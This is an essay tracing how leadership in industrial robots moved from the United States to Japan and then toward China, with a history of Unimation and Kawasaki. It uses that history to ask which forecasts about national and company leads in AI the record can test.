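# What the shift in industrial robotics leadership suggests about how long AI leads last

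## Industrial robots and what it means to lead

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine arm that factories use to weld, paint, lift and assemble. American engineers invented it in the 1950s, and American firms sold the first ones. By about 1990 Japanese and European firms supplied most of the world's robots, and since about 2010 Chinese firms have taken a growing share from them. About five million robots were at work in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the 2026 edition of the International Federation of Robotics' yearly count.

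Unlike older automation, a robot can be reprogrammed. Engineers design a traditional automated line, or "hard automation", around one set of tasks, and a factory often has to tear it down when the product changes. A robot is a standard unit that trades some efficiency for flexibility, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982), a report to the US Congress, explains.

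The arm is a chain of joints on a base, which is usually fixed. It needs six joints to bring a tool to any point at any angle, though a robot that only picks things up and puts them down may need only two or three. The arm ends in a gripper, which holds the work with mechanical fingers, suction or a magnet, or in a tool such as a welding gun. Compressed air, hydraulic fluid or electric motors move the joints. Compressed air is cheap and quick but weak. Hydraulic fluid gives more force, but it leaks, and the arm loses accuracy as the fluid changes temperature. Hydraulics were nevertheless the most common drive in the early 1980s. Two government studies disagreed about electric motors. Hogge and Cutchin (1983), in *Competitive Position of U.S. Producers of Robotics in Domestic and World Markets*, a study for the US International Trade Commission, rated electric robots the strongest and the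 most expensive. Gevarter (1982), in *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, thought electric motors were clean but had little power for their weight, and preferred them for small machines.

The remaining part is the controller, which stores the program and directs the movement. The simplest controllers run each joint until it hits a mechanical stop. A servo-controlled robot measures the position of its joints and corrects errors as it moves, so it can follow a path. An operator could program many of these robots by guiding the arm through the job once, and the controller then replayed the motion.

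Early robots mostly did spot welding (joining sheet metal by passing a strong current between electrodes), spray painting, and the loading and unloading of other machines. Car plants had plenty of this work, and in the early 1980s the car industry had 50 to 60 percent of the robots in the United States. Aircraft makers, who rivet their panels, had almost no use for a welding robot. In Japan, loading, unloading, transfer and sorting made up 61 percent of robot use and welding only 6 percent, according to 1979 figures that Gevarter reproduces. A simple machine that repeats one sequence can do much of that handling work, and American and Japanese statistics differ on whether such a machine counts as a robot.

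### The counting problem

The Japanese industry association sorted robots into six classes. American industry used the word only for "a reprogrammable, multifunctional manipulator", which excluded the two simplest classes. Paul Aron, an analyst at the brokerage Daiwa Securities America, examined the difference in a 1981 paper that the Office of Technology Assessment published with its report. The table gives his estimates for Japan at the end of 1980.

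| Japanese class | How it works | In service in Japan | In the American count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual manipulator | A person operates it directly | 8,790 | No |
| Fixed-sequence | Repeats set steps that are hard to change | 56,460 | No |
| Variable-sequence | Repeats set steps that are easy to change | 6,100 | Yes |
| Playback and numerically controlled | Replays a demonstrated motion, or follows numerical instructions | 3,460 | Yes |
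| Intelligent | Adjusts its actions using sight or touch | 1,690 | Yes |
| All classes | | 76,500 | 11,250 of them |

Aron put the American stock at 4,370 robots. Compared with the Japanese total, that figure put Japan ahead by more than seventeen to one, but the ratio was about 2.6 to one when both countries' robots were counted under the same definition.

The narrow figure is also uncertain. Japanese statisticians had not previously separated fixed-sequence from variable-sequence machines, so Aron had to guess how many of each were running at the end of 1979. He chose 4,300 variable-sequence machines over a rival estimate of 10,250, which would have raised Japan's 1979 total on the American definition from about 7,500 to about 13,400. Hogge and Cutchin give 11,533 for the same date, and Gevarter reproduces a round figure of 10,000. All of these totals are at least twice the American stock,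 which both studies put at a little over 3,000. It is therefore safe to say that Japan had more robots in use, but any exact ratio from these years is doubtful.

Counting robots by value rather than by number narrows the gap between the definitions. The two classes that Americans excluded made up about 77 percent of the machines Japan produced in 1980 but only about 35 percent of their value, because they were cheap. Hogge and Cutchin point out that the wide definition also let Japanese firms claim extra tax depreciation on a broad range of mechanical devices.

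The 1980s counts below use the narrower American definition where the sources allow. The problem of differing definitions has since eased but not disappeared. The current international standard, quoted in the International Federation of Robotics' *Industrial Robots*, defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes", which is close to the old American wording. However, *Systematic Survey on Industrial Robots* (Kodaira, 2024), a history by a former Mitsubishi Electric robot engineer, warns that the Japanese association's headline statistics still include machines that place components on circuit boards, and uses a separate series that excludes them.

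### Five kinds of lead

Even a perfect count of robots in factories would show only who uses the most. The historian Chris Miller, in *Robotics Manufacturing the Rise of Japan*, separates the race to install robots from the race to build the best ones. Understanding the history requires dividing leadership further, into invention, product performance, production, use, and control of key parts.

Leadership in invention is the easiest kind to put a date on, and it can bring in money for a long time. In every year from 1979 to 1983, American robot makers received far more in royalties from abroad than they paid to foreign firms, although a single firm collected nearly all of the receipts. The margin was shrinking fast, with payments rising from 14 percent of receipts in 1981 to 51 percent in 1982.

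Product performance is harder to rank because buyers want different things. Hogge and Cutchin compared American and foreign robots in eight categories. They found the American robots superior in at least two and not much different in the rest, but the foreign robots cost less in five. Miller adds that American firms stayed ahead in software and machine vision through the 1980s, while Japanese firms were stronger in hardware.

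By 1980 Japan clearly led in production, making about 3,200 robots worth $180 million, compared with 1,269 worth $100 million in the United States. These figures cover only robot arms, which are just part of what a factory pays for. Kodaira calls the robot a half-finished product, whose value appears only once engineers have built it into a working line. In the early 1980s installation could cost 175 to 500 percent of the robot's price. A country can stop making arms and still keep much of the business of integrating and installing them.

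Robot use can be measured by the total number of robots or by the number per worker, and the leader can differ between the two measures. In the early 1980s Japan had by far the most robots, but Sweden had one for every 1,000 workers, compared with one for every 4,000 in Japan and one for every 8,000 in the United States.

None of these totals measure control of key parts. Adept Technology, a Californian firm founded by former employees of the American pioneer Unimation, sold the first commercial direct-drive robot in 1984. Its motors turned the joints without gears. The company that developed the motors was for a time their only supplier. In 1986 the Japanese firm NSK bought that company and moved all its manufacturing to Japan. By 1988, according to a book that Miller quotes, Adept was building the motors under licence from Japan, so it still had an advanced product but needed a Japanese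 firm's permission to make its central part.

A country can lead in robot technology without using many robots. In 1983, 80 percent of the world's industrial painting robots used technology from Trallfa, a small Norwegian firm that exported about 95 percent of what it made, but only about 20 robots of any kind were working in Norway. The United States later came close to the opposite position. In 1991 the Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* judged the country "nearly out of the industrial robot business", yet American factories installed almost 38,500 robots in 2025, more than Japanese factories did.

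Norway was a leader in painting robots because of one company, Trallfa, and a single sale or bankruptcy could have ended that lead. A country with many robot makers can keep its lead even if its top firms change. The United States was somewhere between these cases in 1982, with about 50 producers, six of which accounted for about 80 percent of shipments.

Two of those six were at least half foreign-owned. One was a subsidiary of the Swedish electrical company Asea, and the other was a joint venture between General Motors and the Japanese robot maker Fanuc. Hogge and Cutchin list both as American producers, which is accurate about where they operated but misleading about who controlled the technology. Trade figures also depend on what is counted. The Commerce Department put imports at 62.7 percent or more of the American robot market in 1989, and at about 75 percent once it allowed for imported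 robots that firms in the United States had shipped on to customers. Ownership can also change while the factories stay put. The German robot maker KUKA still makes robots in Germany but has belonged to the Chinese group Midea since 2016.

### The shift in outline

The American inventor George Devol applied for a robot patent in 1954, and Unimation built its first robot in 1961. Kawasaki Heavy Industries took a licence from Unimation in 1968 and began making robots in Japan the following year. During the 1970s electric motors and microprocessors made a new kind of robot possible, and many Japanese machinery and electrical firms started to develop their own, as did firms in Sweden and Germany. The Japanese industry treats 1980 as the first year of widespread robot use. By the end of 1982 Japan had 31,900 robots in service, the United States 7,232 and West Germany 3,500. By 1989 imports supplied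 most of the American market. In 2000, by Kodaira's figures, Japanese factories made 85,014 of the 98,667 robots shipped worldwide, or 86 percent. Japan's share has since dropped below half as Chinese production has grown. In 2025 China installed 59 percent of the world's new robots, and Chinese makers supplied more than half of those.

Japan's share fell even though its output more than doubled, to over 200,000 robots a year, because the world market grew about fivefold. Half of that market is now in China. American makers fared much worse in the 1980s. Their shipments fell by a third between 1984 and 1989, while imports doubled.

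How long the American lead lasted depends on the measure. Aron put it at eight years or more over Japan, counting from the first American robot to the first Japanese-built one. By 1978 at the latest, Japan had more robots in service, with 10,095 to America's 2,831. American makers held their home market for longer. Hogge and Cutchin expected imports to take only 18 percent of it in 1983. The United States also still earned more in royalties than it paid that year. A forecast that a lead "will last ten years" would have been right on some of these measures and wrong on others.

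### Which AI forecasts the history could test

Two kinds of forecast about artificial intelligence are at issue: that the United States will stay ahead of China, and that the companies now in front will stay there. Forecasters usually don't say what kind of lead they mean, and the robotics record can test a forecast only once that is clear. If the argument is that a country will keep making the best AI models because it made the first ones, robots are a fair test of how long inventing a technology keeps a country ahead. A forecast based on control of scarce chips needs a comparison with the makers of robot motors and gears instead. If the argument is that AI will speed up the research behind the next AI, the robot makers of the 1980s may provide little evidence for or against it.

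The lead in industrial robots has moved once and may now be moving again, which is too little evidence to estimate how quickly leads are lost. Using robotics to argue that an AI lead will be short would require showing that a particular cause, such as faster adoption by factories in the rival country, moved the lead in robots. It would also require separate evidence that the same cause is at work in AI and is strong enough to matter. The record could also support the view that leads last. Japan was already making more robots than the United States in 1980 and still made most of the world's robots twenty years later, so anyone who cites the American loss as a warning has to explain why Japan kept its lead.

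## Unimation and the American lead, 1954–1983

George Devol was a self-taught inventor from Kentucky who had made sound-recording equipment and worked on magnetic recording. He had noticed how much tooling factories scrapped whenever a product changed, and wanted a machine they could reprogram instead. He applied for a patent, *Programmed article transfer*, in December 1954 and received it in June 1961.

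Joseph Engelberger, who turned Devol's patent into a business, ran a Connecticut division that made jet-engine controls. In an interview with Electronic Design, he remembered saying "Gee, that sounds like a robot" when Devol described the idea. His employer wanted to close the division, but Consolidated Diesel Electric (later Condec), which made military vehicles, bought it and agreed to pay for the robot's development.

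Accounts of these years give different dates. According to Electronic Design, the two men founded their company, Unimation, in 1956. Munson (2010), a physicist on the original team of six, writes in a condensed memoir that they met only in 1957. Schatz's MIT master's thesis, *The Strategic Evolution of the Robotics Industry* (1983), dates the founding to 1962, as a joint venture owned 51 percent by the railway-car maker Pullman and 49 percent by Condec. The 1962 date probably refers to the legal company, since the engineers had by then been building robots inside Condec for several years.

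In 1961 General Motors put the first Unimate to work on an assembly line at its Trenton plant in New Jersey, according to the Henry Ford museum's record of the machine, *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. The robot emptied a die-casting press, picking up red-hot door handles and gearshift knobs and dropping them into cooling liquid. Schatz writes that a prototype arrived at General Motors in 1959 and that the first production machine went to Ford in 1961. But Munson, who helped prepare the machine with serial number 001, agrees with the museum that it went to General Motors.

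Unimation's robot may not have been the first industrial robot. In *Robot History Mystery*, Weber (2016) found an August 1961 trade-magazine article about a rival machine, the TransfeRobot, that was already at work in several factories. One TransfeRobot oiled eight bearings in a clock in one second. Hogge and Cutchin's 1983 trade study makes the narrower claim that Unimation made the first known servo-controlled robot.

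### How the Unimate worked

The Unimate's arm could swing round, tilt and extend, and its wrist had two more movements. A sixth movement would have made it as flexible as a human arm, but the team left it out to save cost and complication. The machine learned and repeated a job roughly as follows:

1. An operator moved the arm to the first position in the job and recorded it.
2. An encoder on each joint expressed that joint's position as a binary number, and the machine stored the numbers on a magnetic drum.
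3. The operator did the same for each later position until the drum held the whole job.
4. In production, the controller read the first set of numbers and compared them with what the encoders were reading at that moment. Wherever the two differed, a valve sent hydraulic fluid to move the joint. When the difference reached zero the joint stopped, and the controller went on to the next set.

The Unimate used servo control and stored its end points as numbers in memory, so a factory could change the robot's job by recording new ones. Programming the first machine took about an hour, according to Assembly Magazine. A robot that relies on mechanical stops can hold only one program at a time, because a technician has to move the stops to change the job. But according to Schatz, a servo-controlled robot needed more instruments, cost more, broke down more often and was harder to maintain.

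The Unimate's memory stored the points where the arm stopped but not the route between them. That was enough for unloading a press or making a spot weld. Spray painting and arc welding (joining metal along a continuous seam) require controlling the arm's whole path and its speed along it.

The team could not buy suitable encoders or a memory that kept its contents when the power went off, so it developed both. Munson dates the finished optical encoder to 1965. The encoder used Gray code, which represents neighbouring positions with numbers that differ in only one digit. A reading taken on the boundary between two positions is therefore off by at most one step.

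Hydraulic drive was a reasonable choice in the late 1950s. An electric motor turns fast and needs gears to produce slow, strong movement, and play between the gear teeth makes the arm's position less certain. A hydraulic supply at about 1,000 pounds per square inch could move a heavy arm with fewer gears. Accounts of the first Unimate's weight differ. Munson remembers 2,700 pounds, while Assembly Magazine gives 4,000 for the arm alone.

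The faults showed at once. Munson writes that the hydraulic system "leaked like a sieve" when the company exhibited the robot in Chicago in 1961. (He places the show at the city's "Cow Palace", but Weber points out that Chicago never had a hall by that name.) Leaks made a mess and stopped production, and Schatz reports that users complained about the downtime. Accuracy drifted with temperature because oil thins as it warms, so more of it flows through the same valve opening. The arm's speed also varied, because the pressure moved between 950 and 1,000 pounds per square inch as the pump cut in and out. This worried Munson when a Unimate had to putt a golf ball live on *The Tonight Show*, though the robot holed the putt.

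Hydraulics became a serious handicap for Unimation only around 1981, when car makers began asking for electric robots. Munson blames hydraulics for much of the company's eventual decline, but its main American competitor also used them for most of this period.

### Selling the Unimate

Unimation spent about $5 million developing the robot and charged $25,000 for the first one, according to Assembly Magazine. At that price, it would have had to sell 200 robots to match its development spending, not counting the cost of building them. Schatz reproduces an estimate by Engelberger that the United States had only about 200 robots in April 1970.

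Unimation sold 10 to 50 systems a year from 1962 to 1967. Each customer needed the machine adapted to its own work, and Unimation's engineers had to help install it. Die casting, which eventually used about 450 Unimates, was the best early market because the work was hot, dangerous and repetitive. Most American manufacturers saw little need for a robot while labour was plentiful.

Two accounts of Unimation's losses differ by a single year's profit. Schatz says the company lost money every year until 1975. Stanley Polcyn, who became its chief operating officer in 1973, told Anandan (2017), in *The Robotmakers*, that it had made a profit in one year before he arrived. Polcyn was speaking more than forty years later and had some reason to remember his own arrival as the turning point. Schatz credits the company's survival to its founders' belief in robots, but its owners' money mattered at least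 as much. Pullman put in $3 million before selling its share to Condec in the 1970s, and by 1981 Unimation owed Condec $19 million for the robot's development.

Unimation also looked for money abroad. It tried a partnership with the British engineering group Guest, Keen and Nettlefolds, but Munson visited the group's plants in 1966 and found old machines and few jobs suitable for robots. Unimation licensed Nokia of Finland to market its robots in Scandinavia and Eastern Europe, and Kawasaki to make them in Japan.

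In Schatz's view, Unimation was effectively the whole robot industry for most of the 1960s. AMF, which made the rival Versatran, sold that business to a conveyor manufacturer in 1969. The long American lead in making robots was therefore partly due to the lack of a market worth competing for. When one appeared, Unimation quickly lost ground even at home. Its share of sales by robot makers based in the United States fell from 44 percent in 1980 to 32 percent in 1982, according to a stockbroker's estimates in Schatz's thesis.

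The robot market began to grow with spot welding. General Motors spent more than $75 million in the late 1960s refitting its plant at Lordstown, Ohio, to build a small car that could compete with imports. According to *GM Centennial* (Weber, 2008), an article that draws on a report from October 1970, the plant had 26 Unimates, each making about 20 welds on every car body. The line built more than 100 cars an hour, so each robot made about 2,000 welds an hour. Other plants built 55 to 60 cars an hour. Machines did over 90 percent of the body welding at Lordstown, compared with 20 to 40 percent elsewhere, but only 26 of its 75 automatic welding devices were robots.

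General Motors had to change the production line as well as buy the robots. Car bodies had previously hung from a conveyor that never stopped, and human welders adjusted as they worked. A Unimate returned to the same points each time and could not detect that the body had moved. Lordstown used an indexed conveyor, which stopped each body in a known place while the robots welded it. The welds were accurate to within a sixteenth of an inch. The plant soon had a bitter strike, but other car makers in America and Europe copied the welding system.

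### Computer control and electric arms

The next advances came from universities and a machine tool maker. Laboratories at MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute began work on robots in the 1960s, and by 1971 researchers were using minicomputers to control arms, with simple force and touch feedback. At Stanford, Victor Scheinman designed a light electric arm for computer control, known as the Stanford arm. Unimation's engineers were mainly mechanical designers, and Schatz judges that the company could not have developed computer control quickly.

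Cincinnati Milacron, then the leading American machine-tool maker, already built computer-controlled machine tools. In 1973 it introduced the T3, the first robot on the market with a minicomputer as its controller. The arm was still hydraulic, but the computer changed how it moved. A Unimate stored the positions of its joints at each stop, whereas a computer can calculate how all the joints must move to keep the tool on a chosen path. Hogge and Cutchin describe two patents from 1975, one for a general-purpose coordinate system and one for guiding a machine along a set path. They do not name the owner, but their description fits Milacron. By 1980 Milacron was selling $29 million of robots a year, about a third of the American industry's sales.

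Unimation bought the expertise it lacked. Scheinman had founded Vicarm in 1974 to sell small electric arms for assembly work. The company had good technology but little money. General Motors was meanwhile working with Unimation on the specification for a robot that could assemble light parts, the Programmable Universal Machine for Assembly, or PUMA. Unimation acquired Vicarm in 1977, adapted its design to the specification, won the contract and shipped the first PUMA to General Motors in 1978. Engineers then used the PUMA's microprocessor controls to improve the older Unimates. In 1980 another American company, Machine Intelligence Corporation, offered a PUMA with a vision system based on research at the Stanford Research Institute.

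By the end of the 1970s, Unimation had a successful electric robot, but it was small. Engelberger still believed the strong robots that car makers needed for welding had to be hydraulic. Polcyn recalls that others in the company disagreed.

Schatz points out that much of this innovation came from customers. General Motors asked for the welding system at Lordstown and helped specify the PUMA, and he thinks finding a profitable job for a robot mattered more than improving the robot. If he is right, the American advantage depended on demanding users at home as well as good engineers, and a country whose factories tried robots on more kinds of work could gain the same advantage.

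### American trade in robots by 1983

By 1983 Japan had far more robots in use than the United States and was making more of them, but the United States still exported more robots than it imported. The table gives Hogge and Cutchin's figures, which come from questionnaires to manufacturers and importers. The 1981 import figure is the difference between the other two.

| Year | Exports ($ million) | Imports ($ million) | Surplus ($ million) |
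|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 1981 | 23.3 | 10.6 | 12.7 |
| 1982 | 20.3 | 15.1 | 5.2 |
| 1983 (forecast) | 33.7 | 28.9 | 4.8 |

The United States exported 428 robots in 1982. About 95 percent of its robot exports between 1979 and 1983 went to Western Europe, according to people in the industry. Most European countries had few robot makers of their own, and American firms offered advanced machines. American firms sold little in Japan, so the surplus depended on Western Europe. Japanese firms, the strongest competitors, had set up sales networks in West Germany, France and Britain but were not yet selling much there.

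The large royalty surplus was a clearer sign of American technical strength. One firm collected nearly all of the royalties, very probably Unimation, which had licensed its technology to Kawasaki, Nokia and, by Munson's account, Sweden's Asea. Royalty payments to foreign firms jumped in 1982 mainly because some American firms stopped importing robots and began building them at home with foreign technology. Munson enjoyed the royalty income but saw that the licensees were taking Unimation's customers and making its technology obsolete.

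The industry lost money despite the surplus and the royalties. The median American producer had losses equal to 9 percent of its sales revenue in 1981 and 42 percent in 1982, and expected 49 percent in 1983. New firms had rushed in with high start-up costs just as a recession cut orders, and factories were running at about half their capacity. Producers still spent the equivalent of 19 percent of the value of their shipments on research in 1982, compared with 5 to 7 percent of sales in most American manufacturing. They expected exports to grow by two-thirds in 1983, but imports were on course to nearly double.

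## Kawasaki's licence and the Japanese robot makers

In 1966 Joseph Engelberger lectured in Tokyo on industrial robots. About 700 executives attended, and the questions afterwards lasted two hours. A similar talk in the United States drew only a handful of people, according to Kawasaki Heavy Industries' *The Kawasaki Robot Story* (2018). Japan's economy was growing by more than 10 percent a year, and its car makers could not hire enough workers.

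The lecture showed Unimation that it had a market in Japan. Its future partner, Kawasaki Aircraft, had been looking for a new product for years. The company, which became part of Kawasaki Heavy Industries in 1969, built machines for making synthetic fibre. Because the fibre industry was moving to Southeast Asia, Kawasaki considered excavators and industrial centrifuges before settling on robots. In 1967 it heard that Unimation wanted a Japanese partner.

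Kawasaki was not on Unimation's shortlist of seven firms. Most of those firms were electrical manufacturers, which Unimation expected to be better at controlling machines. Kawasaki Robotics' *The Day Industrial Robots Were Introduced in Japan* says Unimation changed its mind because Kawasaki's executives kept travelling to the United States to argue their case and because the company had a skill that Unimation needed. The Unimate's joints depended on hydraulic servo valves, which control the flow of oil very finely. Kawasaki already made fibre-spinning pumps to micrometre precision and could make the valves in the same way. This is Kawasaki's own account, and Unimation may have had other reasons.

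### What Unimation sold

Kawasaki and Unimation signed the licence in October 1968. Hogge and Cutchin report that it gave Kawasaki the rights to Unimation's patents and manufacturing processes. Unimation also supplied its designs and a sample robot, and taught its manufacturing methods to three visiting Kawasaki engineers while staff in Japan analysed and tested the sample. Kawasaki finished the first Japanese-built Unimate in May 1969.

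Unimation's policy abroad was to license a capable local company to make and sell its robots. It had little choice, since it was losing money and could not easily pay for a factory and a sales force in Japan. A licence brought in royalties at almost no cost. Over eighteen years, the licence helped to create a competitor in Kawasaki, but it also restricted Kawasaki's sales in Unimation's own foreign markets. Kawasaki later gave that restriction and the high royalties as its reasons for ending the agreement in 1986.

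The first Kawasaki-Unimate cost 12 million yen, about $33,000 at the time, or 400 months' starting pay for a university graduate. It was also unreliable, running on average less than a tenth as long between breakdowns as Japanese car makers required. Nissan installed it anyway in 1972, and Fuji Heavy Industries, Toyota and Toyo Kogyo (now Mazda) followed.

Kawasaki Robotics' *50th Anniversary* credits the robot with doing the work of ten experienced welders. Kawasaki Heavy Industries attributes the same labour saving to a whole production line making 320 welds a minute. This is more believable, because a Unimate at General Motors' Lordstown plant made about 33 welds a minute, so a line that fast would have needed about ten robots.

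Kawasaki took nine years to sell its first 500 robots and only two to sell the next 500. In that time it learned things it could not have got from Unimation's designs. Its engineers worked alongside the car makers' production engineers until they could work out on paper, from the drawings of a car body, where each weld would go, what angle the welding gun would need and how long the job would take.

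Kawasaki still relied on Unimation for its first electric robot, the small PUMA, which it launched in Japan in 1981. When car makers began asking for large electric robots, Unimation could not supply a reliable design. Kawasaki started developing its own to the car makers' requirements in 1982 and had it ready the following year. The robot moved with less vibration than a hydraulic one and used about a third of the power.

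Unimation's 1968 licence to Kawasaki cannot directly explain most of Japan's robot industry, because Kawasaki had only 5.2 percent of Japanese robot sales by 1982. Japanese firms also had other foreign sources of technology. An American company, probably AMF, brought a robot to Japan in 1967, and a Toyota group plant installed it that year. Kobe Steel obtained painting technology from Norway in 1973, and two Swedish firms supplied other robot technology. Without Kawasaki's licence, Japanese robot making would probably have started a little later.

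The licence had an indirect effect, because it let other Japanese engineers see working Unimates. Fanuc, which made numerical controls (the electronic units that direct machine tools), bought a Kawasaki-Unimate in 1974 and later became one of Kawasaki's main rivals.

### Makers that used their own robots

Fanuc used its Unimate to load parts into the machines that made its motors. In 1976, after two years as a robot user, it built a trial electric robot with two other companies, and in 1977 it completed its own Robot Model 1, which only loaded machine tools. A robot normally needs a separate amplifier to power the motor of each joint, but Kodaira explains that Fanuc kept costs down by switching a single amplifier between three joints. The robot cost less than half as much as similar machines. It also caught the attention of General Motors, which formed a joint venture with Fanuc in 1982.

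Many Japanese firms first built robots for their own factories. Hogge and Cutchin put the number of Japanese robot makers at about 250, under Japan's broad definition of a robot, and 80 of those made robots only for themselves. A firm that ran its own robots found their faults before any customer did, and could show buyers a robot at work in a factory. Mitsubishi Electric, Seiko Epson and Yamaha Motor built robots to move and assemble parts in their own plants, then began selling them. The car-parts maker Denso did not sell its robots to outsiders until 1991.

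Yaskawa, an electric motor maker, is a partial exception, having learned from customers' factories as well as its own. It had been building automatic machines to order since the 1960s, using its own servo motors (motors whose position and speed a controller can set precisely). After experimenting with an electric version of the Unimate's arm, it developed a jointed electric robot, the Motoman-L10, in 1976. The first one went to a car-parts factory in Oita in 1977, for arc welding and sealing.

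Japanese manufacturers also helped to design one of the two most common types of robot arm. Hiroshi Makino, who had developed automatic assembly machines for an electrical company, moved to Yamanashi University and built the first SCARA (selective compliance assembly robot arm) there in 1978. The arm is stiff vertically, so it can push a pin or drive a screw downwards, but it gives a little sideways, so the pin can slide into its hole even when the aim is slightly off. Makino recruited the production departments of several manufacturers to test the design in their factories. Some of them, including Yamaha Motor and Seiko Epson, were soon selling SCARA robots, which now make up about a fifth of the robots sold worldwide.

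Kodaira thinks these demanding users were the main reason the industry grew up in Japan. The robots of 1980 were not good enough for car and electronics manufacturers, but the manufacturers found ways to use them and kept giving the robot makers new specifications to meet. Schatz noticed the same thing about General Motors and Unimation. Kodaira spent his career at one of the firms he praises, so he may give them too much credit, but the histories of Kawasaki and Fanuc fit his account.

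American manufacturers also used their own robots, and three of the six largest American robot producers in 1982 were divisions of big manufacturers. Companies that built their own robots could also leave other sellers with fewer customers. Kawasaki began making a SCARA robot under licence from Adept in 1986 but sold few, partly because the electronics companies it hoped to supply were already building their own.

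### A fragmented industry

Matsushita, Japan's leading consumer electronics maker, was also the country's largest robot producer in 1982, with only 9 percent of robot sales. Hogge and Cutchin took the figures in the table from Paul Aron. The figures include some simple machines that Americans would not have counted as robots, but up to 80 percent of the shipments met the American definition.

| Company | Main business | Robot shipments, 1982 ($ million) | Share (%) |
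|---|---|---|---|
| Matsushita Electric | Consumer electronics | 54.2 | 9.0 |
| Hitachi | Electrical equipment | 33.3 | 5.6 |
| Kawasaki Heavy Industries | Ships, aircraft, machinery | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| Yaskawa Electric | Motors | 27.9 | 4.7 |
| Fanuc | Numerical controls | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| Mitsubishi Electric | Electrical equipment | 24.0 | 4.0 |
| Dainichi Kiko | Robots | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Komatsu | Construction machinery | 16.7 | 2.8 |
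| Star Seiki | Robots for unloading plastic-moulding machines | 13.3 | 2.2 |
| Kobe Steel | Steel and machinery | 9.6 | 1.5 |
| All others | | 345.1 | 57.6 |

The ten largest firms had 42 percent of sales between them. In the United States, six firms had about 80 percent.

Japan had too many robot makers for the size of the market. A newspaper survey that Kodaira cites found 84 companies selling 299 models in 1983, when Japan shipped just over 20,000 robots, or about 240 per company and fewer than 70 per model. The robot association's membership rose from 36 firms in 1980 to 75 in 1985, then fell as a rising yen cut exports and prices dropped. Yaskawa, Fanuc, Kawasaki and the machinery maker Nachi-Fujikoshi had already won the contests car makers held to choose their suppliers, and they went on to lead the industry.

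The shake-out did not harm Japan's lead. Hitachi, second in 1982, turned from selling factory robots towards special machines for power stations and other infrastructure, but Japan's share of world robot production still approached 90 percent by the end of the decade. Because so many companies were trying different designs, Japan did not need to pick the right design in advance, and the survivors could take over the customers of those that left.

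### Mansfield's comparison of robot makers

The best evidence on how Japanese and American robot makers differed comes from the economist Edwin Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (1988). He asked robot producers in both countries how much time and money they needed to bring out a new robot, from applied research to the marketing done before the first sale. For robots of similar novelty, importance and complexity, the Japanese firms were about 20 to 30 percent faster and used about 10 percent fewer resources.

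They also spent the money differently. Tooling and manufacturing equipment took 23 percent of the cost in Japan and 4 percent in the United States. Marketing before launch took 10 percent in Japan and 37 percent in the United States. To see what these percentages imply, suppose a new robot costs an American firm $100 and a Japanese firm $90:

| Stage | American firm | Japanese firm |
|---|---|---|
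| Tooling and manufacturing equipment | $4 | $21 |
| Marketing before launch | $37 | $9 |
| Research, design, prototypes and production start-up | $59 | $60 |
| Total | $100 | $90 |

On this rough calculation, the two firms spend almost the same on research, design, prototypes and starting production. The Japanese firm spends $28 less on marketing and $17 more on equipment for making the robot. This fits Mansfield's own conclusion that the Japanese advantage in robots grew as a product moved from research towards the market.

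Mansfield's figures don't show why American firms spent so much on marketing. One likely reason is that they had to find and persuade sceptical outside customers, while a Japanese maker often had its first customer inside the company.

In both countries, the fast-growing robot makers spent a larger share on tooling and a smaller share on marketing than the slow-growing ones. That suggests the Japanese pattern helped firms grow and was not just a national habit. But the cause could run the other way, since a firm that expects to sell many robots has more reason to buy equipment for making them.

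The sample covered almost 90 percent of American robot output but only about 20 percent of Japanese output, and the article does not give the number of robot firms. If the Japanese firms that took part were better run than most, the sample would exaggerate the gap. Whether two robots are equally novel and complex is also partly a matter of opinion. In Mansfield's wider survey of six industries, Japanese firms put their speed advantage at 18 percent, while American firms put it at 6 percent.

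Mansfield's data come from the mid-1980s, when Japan had already been making more robots than the United States for several years, so they are better evidence of how Japanese firms kept their lead than of how they gained it.

Mansfield's other results help explain why a licence could be worth so much in Japan. In a study of 30 matched pairs of large firms in chemicals, machinery and electrical goods, Japanese firms developed products faster and more cheaply than American firms only when the products relied on technology from outside the firm. Such products took the Japanese firms about 25 percent less time and 50 percent less money than products based on their own technology. American firms saved almost nothing by starting from someone else's technology. Mansfield did not run this test on robot makers, but Kawasaki's development of the Unimate also started from outside technology.

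By 1985 Japanese robot makers were developing new technology as well as copying it. They spent 51 percent of their research and development budgets on entirely new products and processes, compared with 46 percent at American robot firms. Mansfield also found that Japanese factories used far more robots per worker, which gave Japanese robot makers a larger home market.

### Motors, gears and controls

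Each joint of an electric robot contains a servo motor, an encoder, a precision reducer and bearings. The motor runs best at several thousand turns a minute, but the joint needs only a few dozen, so the reducer reduces the speed by a factor of about 100. These parts must all fit inside the arm, and every extra kilogram near its end adds to the load on the joints behind it. Japan had strong suppliers of most of these parts, and some of the largest robot makers were suppliers themselves.

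**Numerical controls and servo motors.** Machine tools and robots both need motors that stop in exactly the right place, and electronics to direct them. Fanuc and Yaskawa already made servo motors when they began making robots, so they could use their own. Because many kinds of factory machine needed better motors, robot makers did not have to pay for all the improvements themselves. Japanese and American producers began selling stronger magnets in 1970. In 1982 Masato Sagawa of Sumitomo Special Metals invented the neodymium magnet, which is still the strongest kind. It let designers fit smaller motors inside robot arms.

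Japan led in making robots, but it never controlled every important part. The chips in the controllers were American designs. Kodaira writes that early Japanese robots usually used the Z80, a processor from the Californian company Zilog. The controller has to recalculate the joint angles every few milliseconds, and the first chips could barely keep up, so Japanese makers moved to faster processors by the mid-1980s. The leading processors in Kodaira's list all came from American companies.

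The load on a robot's joint changes size and direction as the arm swings, so an ordinary bearing wears badly. Robot makers often use crossed-roller bearings, in which neighbouring rollers lie at right angles, so one compact bearing can take loads from several directions. Fanuc also chose ball screws for its first robot because they were reliable. A ball screw uses rolling balls to turn a motor's rotation into straight movement.

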